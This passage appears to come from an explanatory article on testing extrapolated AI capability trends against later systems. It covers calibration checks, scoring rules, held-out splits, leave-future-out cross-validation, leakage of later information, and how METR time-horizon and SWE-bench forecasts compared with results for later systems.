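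The analyst must choose this statistic before seeing the later results. Someone who tries four statistics and rejects the trend if any p-value is below 0.05 can reject a correct trend up to 20% of the time. Statistics from the same systems are also correlated, which complicates any correction. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) combines correlated p-values by averaging $\tan\big((0.5 - p)\pi\big)$ and converting the average back into a single p-value. For example, two-sided p-values of 0.01, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 combine to about 0.037. The conversion is approximate and works best for small p-values.

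### PIT values, coverage and width

Forecasters can also examine each later system separately by calculating its probability integral transform (PIT) value, the share of the predictive distribution that lies below the observed result. With simulated data, this is the share of replicated horizons at or below the real one. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of PIT values should fall below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

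A horizon of 50 hours measured in month 30 is 2.9 times the central forecast of about 17 hours. The error is 1.55 doublings, or 2.12 times the forecast's standard error of 0.73 doublings. Its PIT value on the *t* distribution with 6 degrees of freedom is about 0.96, so if the trend holds, roughly 4% of new systems at that date would have a horizon this long or longer. The two-sided p-value is 0.08.

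An analyst who used the band for the trend line itself would get a PIT value of 0.987 and a two-sided p-value of 0.03, and would wrongly reject the trend at the 5% level. In *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, Dutta and Moran (2026) demonstrate the same kind of mistake in another setting. They generated replicated data by reusing the hidden traits inferred for existing samples instead of drawing new ones. This left out the variation between samples, so the p-values were not uniform even when the statistical model was correct.

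Counts need a small adjustment. If a system makes eight runs at a task, the number of successes can take only nine values, so the PIT values come in steps and cannot be uniform even for a perfect forecast. The randomised version draws a number $v$ between 0 and 1 and spreads each step out evenly:

$$u = F(k-1) + v\,\big(F(k) - F(k-1)\big)$$

$F(k)$ is the predicted probability of at most $k$ successes. If eight independent runs each have a 50% chance of success and six succeed, the PIT value is drawn at random between 0.86 and 0.96. *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) recommends this randomized version, or a non-random equivalent, when counts are low.

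With many forecasts, a histogram of PIT values shows what kind of error they share. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) list the usual patterns in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, because too many results land in their tails, while a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope to one side usually indicates bias. For an AI trend, a pile-up of PIT values near 1 would mean that progress was faster than predicted.

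A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. If one company's systems always landed in the upper half of their predictive distributions and another's always landed in the lower half, the combined histogram could still be flat. Checking each group separately would reveal the problem. For this reason, *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* compares real and simulated medians region by region in one example.

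PIT values from a single fit are also correlated, because an error in the line affects them all. If the trend holds in the example, the chance that all four later systems have PIT values above one half is about 19%, compared with 6% if the values were independent. A standard test of uniformity would therefore reject correct trends too often. Tesso and Vehtari find that standard tests reject too rarely in leave-one-out checks, which predict each result from all the others. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied work.

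If the data are in time order, another option is to forecast one system, add its result to the fit, and then forecast the next. Tesso and Vehtari point out that this sequential check avoids double use of the data. However, it tests a shorter forecast, which in the example would be three months ahead, when the forecaster may care about three years.

Coverage, a coarser summary of the same information, is the share of held-out results that fall inside intervals of a stated level. About 90% of results should fall inside the 90% intervals, for example. The 50-hour result lies inside its 95% interval but outside its 90% interval, which ends at about 46 hours. Coverage shows whether intervals are too narrow or too wide on average, but not how far outside an interval a result fell or whether it was too high or too low.

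Uselessly wide intervals can also easily achieve good coverage, so forecasters report width as well. At month 30, the upper end of the 95% interval is 12 times the lower end. The usual rule, given by Bosse and colleagues, is to make forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated. Width depends only on the forecast, so a narrow interval has no merit if the results keep falling outside it.

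### Scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and width in one number. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other distribution does worse. Forecasters therefore have no reason to exaggerate or hedge. The formulas here treat lower scores as better, as does most recent work according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), although Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better.

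The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In the example, the trend gives a 26% chance that the month-30 system will have a horizon above 24 hours. A result of 50 hours means the event happened, so the score is about 0.54. A forecaster who said 50% would have scored 0.25. The score does not depend on how far the result is above the threshold, so 25 hours and 250 hours would score the same.

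The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses distances instead:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the result, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution $F$. The first term is the average distance between the draws and the result, and the second adjusts for the spread among the draws. The CRPS also equals the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

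The table compares the full predictive distribution with the overconfident one that treats the fitted line as exact. Horizons are in doublings, and lower scores are better.

| Score and forecast | Result of 17 hours | Result of 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, full distribution | 0.65 | 2.61 |
| Log score, line treated as exact | 0.23 | 5.04 |
| CRPS, full distribution | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| CRPS, line treated as exact | 0.12 | 1.27 |

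The overconfident forecast scores better when the result matches the central forecast and worse when the result is far from it. A single result can therefore favor a bad forecasting method, and only the average over many results gives a fair comparison. At 50 hours, the log score penalizes the overconfidence much more heavily than the CRPS does. The log score is thus good at detecting intervals that are too narrow, but a single outlier can dominate its average.

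Bosse and colleagues note that when a forecast consists of simulated draws, the log score requires an estimate of the density, which can take many draws. The CRPS can be computed directly from the draws, but it depends on the scale used to measure horizons. In hours, a miss on a 50-hour horizon counts far more than a proportionally equal miss on a 1-hour horizon, while in doublings the two count the same. The choice of scale does not affect the difference between two forecasts' log scores.

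Scores rank forecasts but do not show whether the best one is good enough. To judge a CRPS of 1.11, the analyst can score every replicated result in the same way and see how many score worse. If the trend holds, about 8% of results at month 30 would score worse, which agrees with the two-sided p-value. A poor score also does not identify its cause, because it can come from bias or from a forecast that is too wide or too narrow, so the analyst still needs the PIT values and the test statistics.

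### Interpreting the 50-hour result

At the usual 5% level, the 50-hour system's result does not contradict the trend. But the result falls outside the 90% prediction interval, so an analyst who had chosen that interval in advance would have to report that the trend failed the check. Changing the level in either direction after seeing the result would not be legitimate.

The result does not confirm the trend either. If the doubling time had fallen to three months after month 21, the central forecast for month 30 would be about 48 hours, close to the 50 hours the evaluators measured. With the same uncertainty around each forecast, the probability density at 50 hours is about seven times higher under the faster trend than under the original. This ratio overstates the case for acceleration, because the analyst could have picked the faster trend to match the result. A later system would be a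 fairer test. For month 33, the original trend predicts about 24 hours and the faster one about 97.

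## Held-out tasks test a different claim from held-out systems

METR's data form a grid, with systems along one side, tasks along the other and repeated runs in each cell. An analyst can hold out runs, tasks, task families or systems, but only splitting the systems by release date tests whether the trend from one system to the next continues.

### What each split tests

| Held out | What the fit still includes | Claim tested |
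|---|---|---|
| Some runs | Other runs of the same system at the same task | A system's results repeat |
| Single tasks | Other tasks from the same family | Predictions carry over to similar tasks |
| Task families | The same system's results on other families | Predictions carry over to less familiar tasks of the same general kind |
| A benchmark | The same system's scores on other benchmarks | Scores on one benchmark follow from scores on others |
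| Systems chosen at random | Older and newer systems | Predictions carry over to other systems from the same period |
| Systems released after a cutoff | Earlier systems only | The trend continues |

"Extrapolation" can refer to several of these splits. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), it means predicting a system's results on tasks it has not attempted, while "interpolation" means predicting its results on new questions from tasks it has attempted. Both tests split the systems at random, with 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, so neither tests predictions about progress over time.

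### Repeated runs mostly agree

Held-out runs are easy to predict, because a system tends to solve a given task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of a system's runs at a task had the same outcome. This was true of 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, whereas they expected about 60% if the runs were independent and had the success probabilities given by a fitted time-horizon curve.

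Even independent runs often all succeed or all fail when tasks are much easier or harder than a system's limit. If each run has a 98% chance of success, for example, eight independent runs all succeed about 85% of the time. The remaining gap, between 60% and 83%, could come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, from correlation between runs, or both. The 60% figure assumes the curve's probabilities are right, so the comparison alone cannot separate these two explanations.

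An analyst who held out one run from each cell could predict its result by copying that of another run in the same cell, and would be right in at least 83% of cells. Copying could not predict results for a new task or a new system. More runs make a measured success rate more precise, but they are a poor substitute for testing on new tasks.

### METR's comparison of curves

Holding out single tasks has a similar weakness, because a system's results on the other tasks in a family can almost reveal its result on the missing one. In March 2026 Alexander Barry, writing for METR, therefore held out whole task families when comparing the standard time-horizon curve with eleven alternatives. The procedure had four steps.

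1. Choose one system and one task family, and remove that system's runs on the family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining runs.
3. Predict the system's success rate on each task in the family, and score the predictions by squared error and by the log score.
4. Repeat this for every system and family, and combine the scores, weighting each family by the square root of its number of tasks.

Barry was looking for alternatives to the standard curve because failures on easy tasks distort it. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but systems occasionally fail them. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon of the strongest systems and lowers their 80% horizon. When Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change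 only improved its results.

Several alternatives limit the influence of such failures. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, and another uses the same cap but also allows for correlation between runs. Others use curves that approach certainty more slowly, or minimise squared error instead of maximising the likelihood. A Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, treats a failed task like a death. Four more fit the data without a fixed equation, including a rolling average over tasks of similar length. The last alternative keeps the logistic curve but gives every system the same slope.

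The logistic version with a shared slope predicted best on both scores. The standard curve, the Weibull curve, a local regression and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well.

A shared slope helps because a single system's results give a poor estimate of its slope. Suppose a task is one sixteenth as long as a system's horizon. With logarithms to base 2, a slope of 0.4 gives the system an 83% chance of success, and a slope of 0.6 gives it 92%. If the data for one system cannot distinguish the two slopes, predictions for that system on short and long tasks will contain errors unrelated to its ability. Pooling all the systems removes most of this noise, but it ignores any real differences in slope.

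Barry first tried moving each system's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving the further the slopes were moved. Moving them all the way gives every system the same slope. The systems may still have different slopes, but the differences were too small, or the data too few, for estimating each slope separately to improve predictions.

The comparison also does little to show which curve gives the right horizon for the newest system. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve produced 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2, even though several of the curves predicted held-out families about equally well. The scores average over all systems and task lengths, but the curves disagree mostly at the long end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A forecaster extending the trend relies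 heavily on the newest horizons, which this test constrains least.

### One difficulty curve for every system

In their five-part test on METR's task families, Nguyen and Fithian used the shared-slope curve as the baseline and held out each part for all systems at once. But in Barry's test, other systems' runs on the held-out family could still influence the shared slope.

They judged each prediction by 12 metrics, which combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks: equally, by family, or by a compromise between the two. Two of the rules are the log and Brier scores. The other two score the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The baseline beat METR's original curve, which has separate slopes, on 11 of the 12 metrics.

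Nguyen and Fithian use one flexible curve for difficulty across all the systems. It is a monotone spline, which can bend but never reverses direction. The simpler version of their statistical model changes only the curve, while the fuller one also adds family effects, task effects and correlation between runs. Both had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 metrics. In Barry's comparison, each system had its own spline, and these had not beaten the shared slope, probably because one system has too few results to determine a whole curve.

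The improvement comes mainly from the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A straight line can't follow this stretch, so it fits poorly for systems whose limits lie there. Six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, account for much of the gain. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. For most systems, the difference in scores is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

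The better curve matters more for interpreting past results than for projecting the latest systems. Beyond 30 hours, the curve could flatten again, which would speed up the growth of horizons, or steepen, which would slow it. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the nearly straight relationship found so far. Holding out random folds of task families cannot test whether they do, because tasks of most lengths remain in the fit. An analyst could get some evidence by fitting the curve to tasks of up to four hours and predicting the results on longer ones.

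### Predicting one benchmark from the others

The same kind of test can be run on whole benchmarks by hiding a benchmark instead of a task family. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used this to test whether a single index of general ability captures everything useful in a set of scores. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, where 96 systems had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Some of these systems were the same AI model with different settings. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with tools.

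For each of these four "economic" benchmarks, Zhu predicted the systems' scores from their results on the other eleven. Zhu did this once with a single index, the average score, and once with three factors, which are weighted combinations of benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Zhu split the systems into five groups, calculated the factors and fitted the regression on four, and then predicted scores for the fifth.

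The single index explained 77% of the variance in held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. On scores scaled to a variance of 1, the three factors lowered squared error by an average of 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The interval for τ²-Bench, a test of tool use, included zero, but those for the other three tests did not. Removing duplicate versions of the same AI model left 89 systems and an average reduction of 0.038, so near-copies on both sides of the split did not create the improvement.

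The result depends on the regression method. With three factors instead of one index, both linear methods improved by about 0.04, but the two methods based on decision trees did worse, random forests by 0.23 and gradient boosting by 0.18. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they had the smallest errors. With those methods, the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The evidence suggests that one index misses some of the differences between systems, but it doesn't suggest that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability.

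Zhu's test does not extrapolate in time, since each fold mixes old and new systems. It also fits the regression to the training systems' scores on the hidden benchmark, so it cannot show how systems will do on a benchmark that no system has taken. On random folds, one of the study's simpler predictors, a random forest using only release timing and system size, explained 46% of the variance in economic scores. But a random forest averages scores from its training data, so it can never predict a score above the highest one there. It therefore cannot forecast a new record, and testing on random folds does not reveal this.

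### Later systems with some scores already known

Some tests hold out later systems but give the statistical model some of those systems' scores. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores from 84 systems on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible system-benchmark pairs. A statistical model that described each system with just two numbers recovered randomly hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. For each of 27 systems, they then fitted the model only to systems released earlier, revealed five of the new system's scores and predicted the rest, with a median error of 4.83 points.

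The small difference between the two errors is good evidence that relationships between benchmarks hold from one generation of systems to the next. It is not evidence about the pace of progress, because the five revealed scores already show how capable the new system is. A trend forecast has to predict that capability before anyone has tested the system.

Tests that separate systems by strength have the same limitation. Researchers use them to check shortened benchmarks, in which a system answers only some of the questions and a formula estimates its full score. *Zipbench* (2026) built shortened benchmarks from the weaker 75% of systems and estimated the stronger systems' scores with an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 points across all the ranges tried.

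*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a more demanding test, building shortened benchmarks from the weakest 50% or 70% of systems and testing them on the top 30%. All but one of the elaborate methods did worse than averaging the scores on a random sample of questions. The methods relied on patterns among the weaker systems that did not hold for the stronger ones. Good performance on a random split therefore does not guarantee good performance on better systems, even when those systems have answered some of the questions.

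### Leave-future-out cross-validation

Cross-validation repeats the split many times, so the conclusion does not depend on a single cutoff. In its most common form, leave-one-out, the analyst predicts each result from all the others. For a trend, this means using results from 2025 systems to predict the result of a 2024 system, which no forecaster could have done in 2024.

Suppose evaluators measure a system every three months from month 0 to month 21, and horizons double every six months up to month 12 and every three months after that, with no random scatter. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the five systems up to month 12 will predict a horizon for month 21 that is too short by a factor of 2.8. Leave-one-out predicts month 21 from the other seven systems, including those from months 15 and 18, and its prediction is too short by a factor of only 1.6. When it predicts month 18, it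 uses systems from both before and after that month, and the real horizon is only 12% longer than predicted.

Leave-one-out error understates forecast error even if the trend never changes. In the earlier example of eight systems scattered around a fitted line by 0.5 doublings, the typical leave-one-out error is 0.58 doublings, but a forecast three years past the last system has a typical error of 1.31 doublings.

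Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a version that respects the order of events. The analyst chooses a minimum number of results, $L$, fits the statistical model to the first $L$, and predicts the next $M$. Then the analyst adds one result to the fit and repeats the process until fewer than $M$ results remain. With $N$ results in total, the overall score is

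$$\text{ELPD}_{\text{LFO}} = \sum_{i=L}^{N-M} \log p(y_{i+1}, \dots, y_{i+M} \mid y_1, \dots, y_i)$$

ELPD stands for expected log predictive density. Each term is the negated log score for the next $M$ results, so higher totals are better. Pimpale and colleagues used an expanding window of this kind to compare forecasts of AI benchmark scores.

The choice of $M$ should match the intended forecast. Eight systems spaced three months apart, with at least four in each fit, allow four forecasts of the next system but only two that cover the next nine months. Those two also share most of their data. Leave-future-out therefore makes better use of a short record, but eight systems are still a small sample.

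Bürkner and colleagues simulated series of 200 observations from six processes. Leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of one-step forecasts for every process except the constant one, particularly for those with a trend. They found the same bias in 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron. The total log density for 78 yearly forecasts was −93.48 with leave-future-out and −88.9 with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out therefore overstated the density given to a typical year's level by about 6%. In a worked guide from Stan, a software project for Bayesian statistics, the same analysis gives slightly different results but the same ordering.

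The bias is modest for the lake because each forecast looks only one year ahead. The gap widens as forecasts look further ahead. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error is 0.74 when estimating a missing point from the values on both sides, and 2.15 when predicting ten steps ahead. Hiding neighbouring points along with the target makes the test harder and more like forecasting, but which points to hide depends on the series.

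Exact leave-future-out requires a new fit for every forecast. Bürkner and colleagues avoid most of these refits by reusing the draws from an earlier fit. Each draw represents one possible set of parameters, and the shortcut gives more weight to draws under which the newly added results were likely. Eventually a few draws carry nearly all the weight and the approximation becomes unreliable. The analyst checks for this with a diagnostic called the Pareto $k$ and refits the statistical model when it exceeds 0.7.

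For Lake Huron, three refits were enough for all 78 forecasts, and the approximate total of −93.62 was almost the same as the exact total. The shortcut is unnecessary for fitting a straight line to a few dozen horizons, but it is useful for statistical models that estimate a difficulty for every task.

### How later information leaks into the fit

A release-date split can fail even when the fit excludes the later systems' horizons, because information about them can enter it in other ways.

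Task difficulties are one such route. Suppose every system before the cutoff fails a task, and a later system solves it in seven of eight runs. If the analyst estimates difficulties from all the systems together, the task will come out as fairly easy for the later system, because only a low difficulty relative to that system's ability fits seven successes. A "forecast" that uses this difficulty will then predict that the later system probably succeeds. The same problem affects the benchmark weights in a capability index, the slope shared by all systems, and Nguyen and Fithian's spline. The analyst has to estimate each from the earlier systems alone. Zhu took this precaution in a different setting, recalculating the factor weights and the scaling of the scores without the held-out systems.

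Release dates can also be misleading, since evaluators often test old systems on new benchmarks. If a system from 2023 received a score in 2026, splitting by release date includes that score in the data used to fit a forecast dated 2024. The analyst has to record both when each system came out and when each score became available.

An analyst testing a forecast from 2025 also has to decide whether to use the horizons METR published then or the corrected ones. In March 2026, METR fixed a regularization mistake that had lowered the 50% horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, making progress look somewhat faster than it was. Using the published figures tests the forecast that people actually received, errors included. Using corrected figures for both the earlier and the later systems tests the forecasting method, but the analyst should not present the result as something a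 forecaster could have calculated in 2025. The tasks that METR added in January 2026 require the same choice, because they changed the estimated horizons of systems released long before.

The hardest leak to remove is the analyst's own knowledge of what happened. Someone who knows that horizons grew faster from 2024 can start the fit in that year, or pick a curve that bends upwards, and then report that the forecast passed. The analyst can partly prevent this by comparing the candidate curves at each cutoff, using only earlier systems, and forecasting with the one that performs best. Hindsight can still influence which curves are included as candidates.

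Writing the plan down in advance also helps, provided it covers every choice that matters. Zhu reports that the plan for the benchmark study, including its hypotheses and thresholds, was complete 59 minutes before the leaderboard data were captured. The plan did not specify the regression method, and whether three factors beat one index turned out to depend on that method. For an AI trend, the plan would need to fix the starting date, the curve, the treatment of corrected data and the test statistic before the later systems are evaluated.

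## How extrapolated trends fared against systems released later

Researchers have rarely applied the whole procedure to AI trends. Some have measured the errors of point forecasts on later systems, and others have simulated a range of future results without comparing it with the results evaluators then measured.

### Predicting scores from dates and from known ability

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test on later systems, comparing six ways of forecasting benchmark scores. Two of the six fit an S-shaped curve directly to scores plotted against release date or training compute. The other four go through a general measure of capability, $z$:

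$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of the compute. The variable $z$ is either a system's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two systems' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between systems. The other letters are fitted constants.

The data covered 38 systems and six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the systems by release date into four groups of about equal size and used an expanding window, predicting each of the last three groups from all the earlier ones.

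The first test covered only the step from a predictor to the benchmark score, using each later system's actual value of the predictor. When PC-1 was the predictor, it was calculated without the target benchmark or later data. Errors are root mean squares, in percentage points.

| Predictor | Error on later systems |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

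Knowing a system's capability more than halves the error compared with knowing only its release date. But PC-1 and Elo ratings, the measures with the two smallest errors, exist only after people have tested the system, so predictions based on them are not trend forecasts. The error for release date has a different problem, which is that the test included both weak and strong systems. Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama system about one seventieth its size both came out in September 2024, but they scored 56% and 17% on the same knowledge test, so no curve based on dates alone could predict both scores.

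The second test checked the full prediction from date or compute to score, and it included only frontier systems. A system counted as frontier if no system with an earlier date, or with less compute, had scored higher.

| Method | Error from compute | Error from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

This is a proper release-date split, and the forecasts that start from a date use only information a forecaster would have had at the time. The ranking of the methods is uncertain, though, because few systems are on the frontier. Forecasting through Elo gives the second-best result from dates and the worst from compute, and that difference may be partly noise. The data also cover only March 2023 to September 2024, and some test periods last just two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about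 longer forecasts.

These tests produced only point errors, not a simulated range for each held-out score, so it is unclear whether a miss of 9.5 points is unusual.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which systems fix real software bugs, using the method that predicts Elo from date and then score from Elo. Their two forecasts for January 2026 differ in elicitation, the effort put into tools, prompts and extra computation to improve a system's performance. The low-elicitation forecast, 54%, used only results from their own simple set-up, which gave every system two command shells and a file editor and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast, 87%, also used the best results on public leaderboards.

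Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, among the highest published results at the time. Companies choose the settings for the scores they announce, so the fair comparison is with the forecast of 87%. That forecast was about six points too high, although its makers had worried that it was too low because it ignored systems' growing use of computation while answering. The error was smaller than the typical 9.5 points in the earlier test, which covered much shorter periods. This is a good result for an 11-month forecast, though faulty tests in the benchmark make the last few points hard to interpret.

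Elicitation alone can account for the 27-point gap between the 54% forecast and the 80.8% score, so the gap is not evidence that progress was far faster than predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple set-up and 62% in the best public one. Testing the lower forecast would require running a system from early 2026 in the simple set-up with the same limits.

Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times to produce ranges for the dates at which systems would reach certain scores. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the central date was March 2026 and the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. A best score of about 81% in February 2026 is compatible with that. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the interval for reaching the level of a human expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that it would be hard to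 contradict. They did not calculate such ranges for the systems in their earlier test, where they could have counted how many results fell inside them.

### One year at the 207-day pace

METR's time horizons allow a rough test of the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest system in their fit, came out on 24 February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's enlarged suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so the trend predicts

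$$60 \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, stretches the prediction only to between 2.7 and 4.2 hours. Going from one hour to 12 in that time takes a doubling every 97 days or so.

Two systems released in between were also above the prediction.

| System | Release | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Ratio |
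|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 3.8 |

Changes in METR's method explain part of these gaps. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, only 1.3 times the prediction. The first two measurements in the table also predate the correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure already includes this correction, so the correction doesn't explain the largest gap.

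This is only a partial predictive check. The calculation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon instead of the fitted line, so any error in that horizon carries over to every prediction. It leaves out scatter between systems and measurement noise. It also compares the forecast with systems picked because they set records, not with every system METR measured.

A rough estimate shows how much the noise matters. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. Read as a 95% interval, that is a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings. Suppose that systems also stray from the trend by 0.4 doublings. Both kinds of noise affect the first system as well as the last, and uncertainty about the slope adds about 0.16, so the standard deviation of the forecast error is

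$$\sqrt{2\,(0.51^2 + 0.4^2) + 0.16^2} \approx 0.93 \text{ doublings}$$

The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 then runs from 0.9 to 11.3 hours, so the measured 12 hours falls just above it. If systems deviated from the trend by 0.5 doublings instead, the upper end would be 12.8 hours and the range would include the measured result.

Most of that width comes from starting the extrapolation at a single system. If the trend line through all the earlier systems also passed through 60 minutes in February 2025, and its height were known exactly, the range would shrink to between 1.3 and 7.9 hours, and the result would fall well outside it. METR also notes that errors are correlated between systems, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than the separate error bars imply. The 207-day trend was therefore probably too slow for this period, but determining how strong the evidence is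 would require a simulation with METR's actual tasks and runs.

Expert judgement could also underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes predictions for 2026 that a forecaster now at METR made on 14 January. By February, the forecaster considered the software engineering predictions much too conservative.

### Four curves with nearly the same fit

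When later systems beat a forecast, the trend may have sped up, or it may have been curving upwards all along. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested several curves on METR's results for systems up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The statistical model is a version of item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends on its length and a system's ability depends on its release date, with random deviations from both relationships. Moss changed only the curve linking ability to release date.

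The linear curve corresponds to a horizon that grows exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. With the quadratic curve, that growth accelerates. With a power law, it can stay exponential, accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. The leave-one-out scores of the four curves differed by at most about 6 points, and their Brier scores were practically identical, at 0.067.

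The curves' near-equal scores are weak evidence that they would forecast equally well, because leave-one-out testing keeps a system's other results in the fit. Scores from a test that hid all the results of the latest systems would depend much more on the shape of the curve, but Moss did not run such a test.

The forecasts differ considerably. The table gives the average simulated date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has used 125 years as a threshold for fully automated coding.

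| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss simulated these intervals from the fitted parameters, but they have not been tested against any held-out system. Moss considers them too narrow because the fit treats the human completion times as exact. The choice of curve depends largely on the forecaster's prior. Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date.

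Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of the curves probably fit its early years badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. Moss refitted all four curves to the longer record, and the largest difference in leave-one-out scores fell to about 3 points. However, the longer record has a kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fits well. Korenblit then fitted a line with a bend, estimated to fall in early 2024. The bent line received 64% of the weight in the best-predicting combination of it and a straight line, but Korenblit called the two fits almost equal.

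Kwa and Moss also disagreed about the 80% horizon. Moss argued that METR overstated it by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's figure was for a task of typical difficulty for its length, while a randomly chosen task might be much harder. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. Moss accepted that this description of METR's method had been wrong, but did not accept that the curve gives the success rate on a random task.

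Barry, who had built his own Bayesian version, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's came out short because the fit treats rough estimates of human time like timed attempts, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty. He recalled that only about 60% of the estimates he had heard about were within a factor of three of the timed result.

This disagreement is large for present-day systems but smaller for forecasts. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the forecast date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months under the linear curve and 11 months under the quadratic one, because the slope stays about the same.

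Later systems could rule out some of the curves, but perhaps not soon. If a system reached a one-month horizon before March 2028, the date would fall outside the linear interval. If none had reached it by November 2028, the quadratic interval would be wrong. A system that first reached it between those dates would be compatible with both intervals. Reaching it at any date would be strong evidence against the saturating curve. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two months after GPT-5.2, too soon for the three rising curves to have diverged much.

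Evaluators must also be able to measure the horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In a reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a METR researcher thought it plausible that METR would be able to tell whether the next year's systems make people ten times as productive, but not whether their horizon exceeds 200 hours. Without longer tasks or another measure, horizon measurements will stop before the extrapolated curves diverge.

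### A rival curve with a ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their simpler alternative is an S-shaped curve for the horizon itself:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found an inflection point far in the future.

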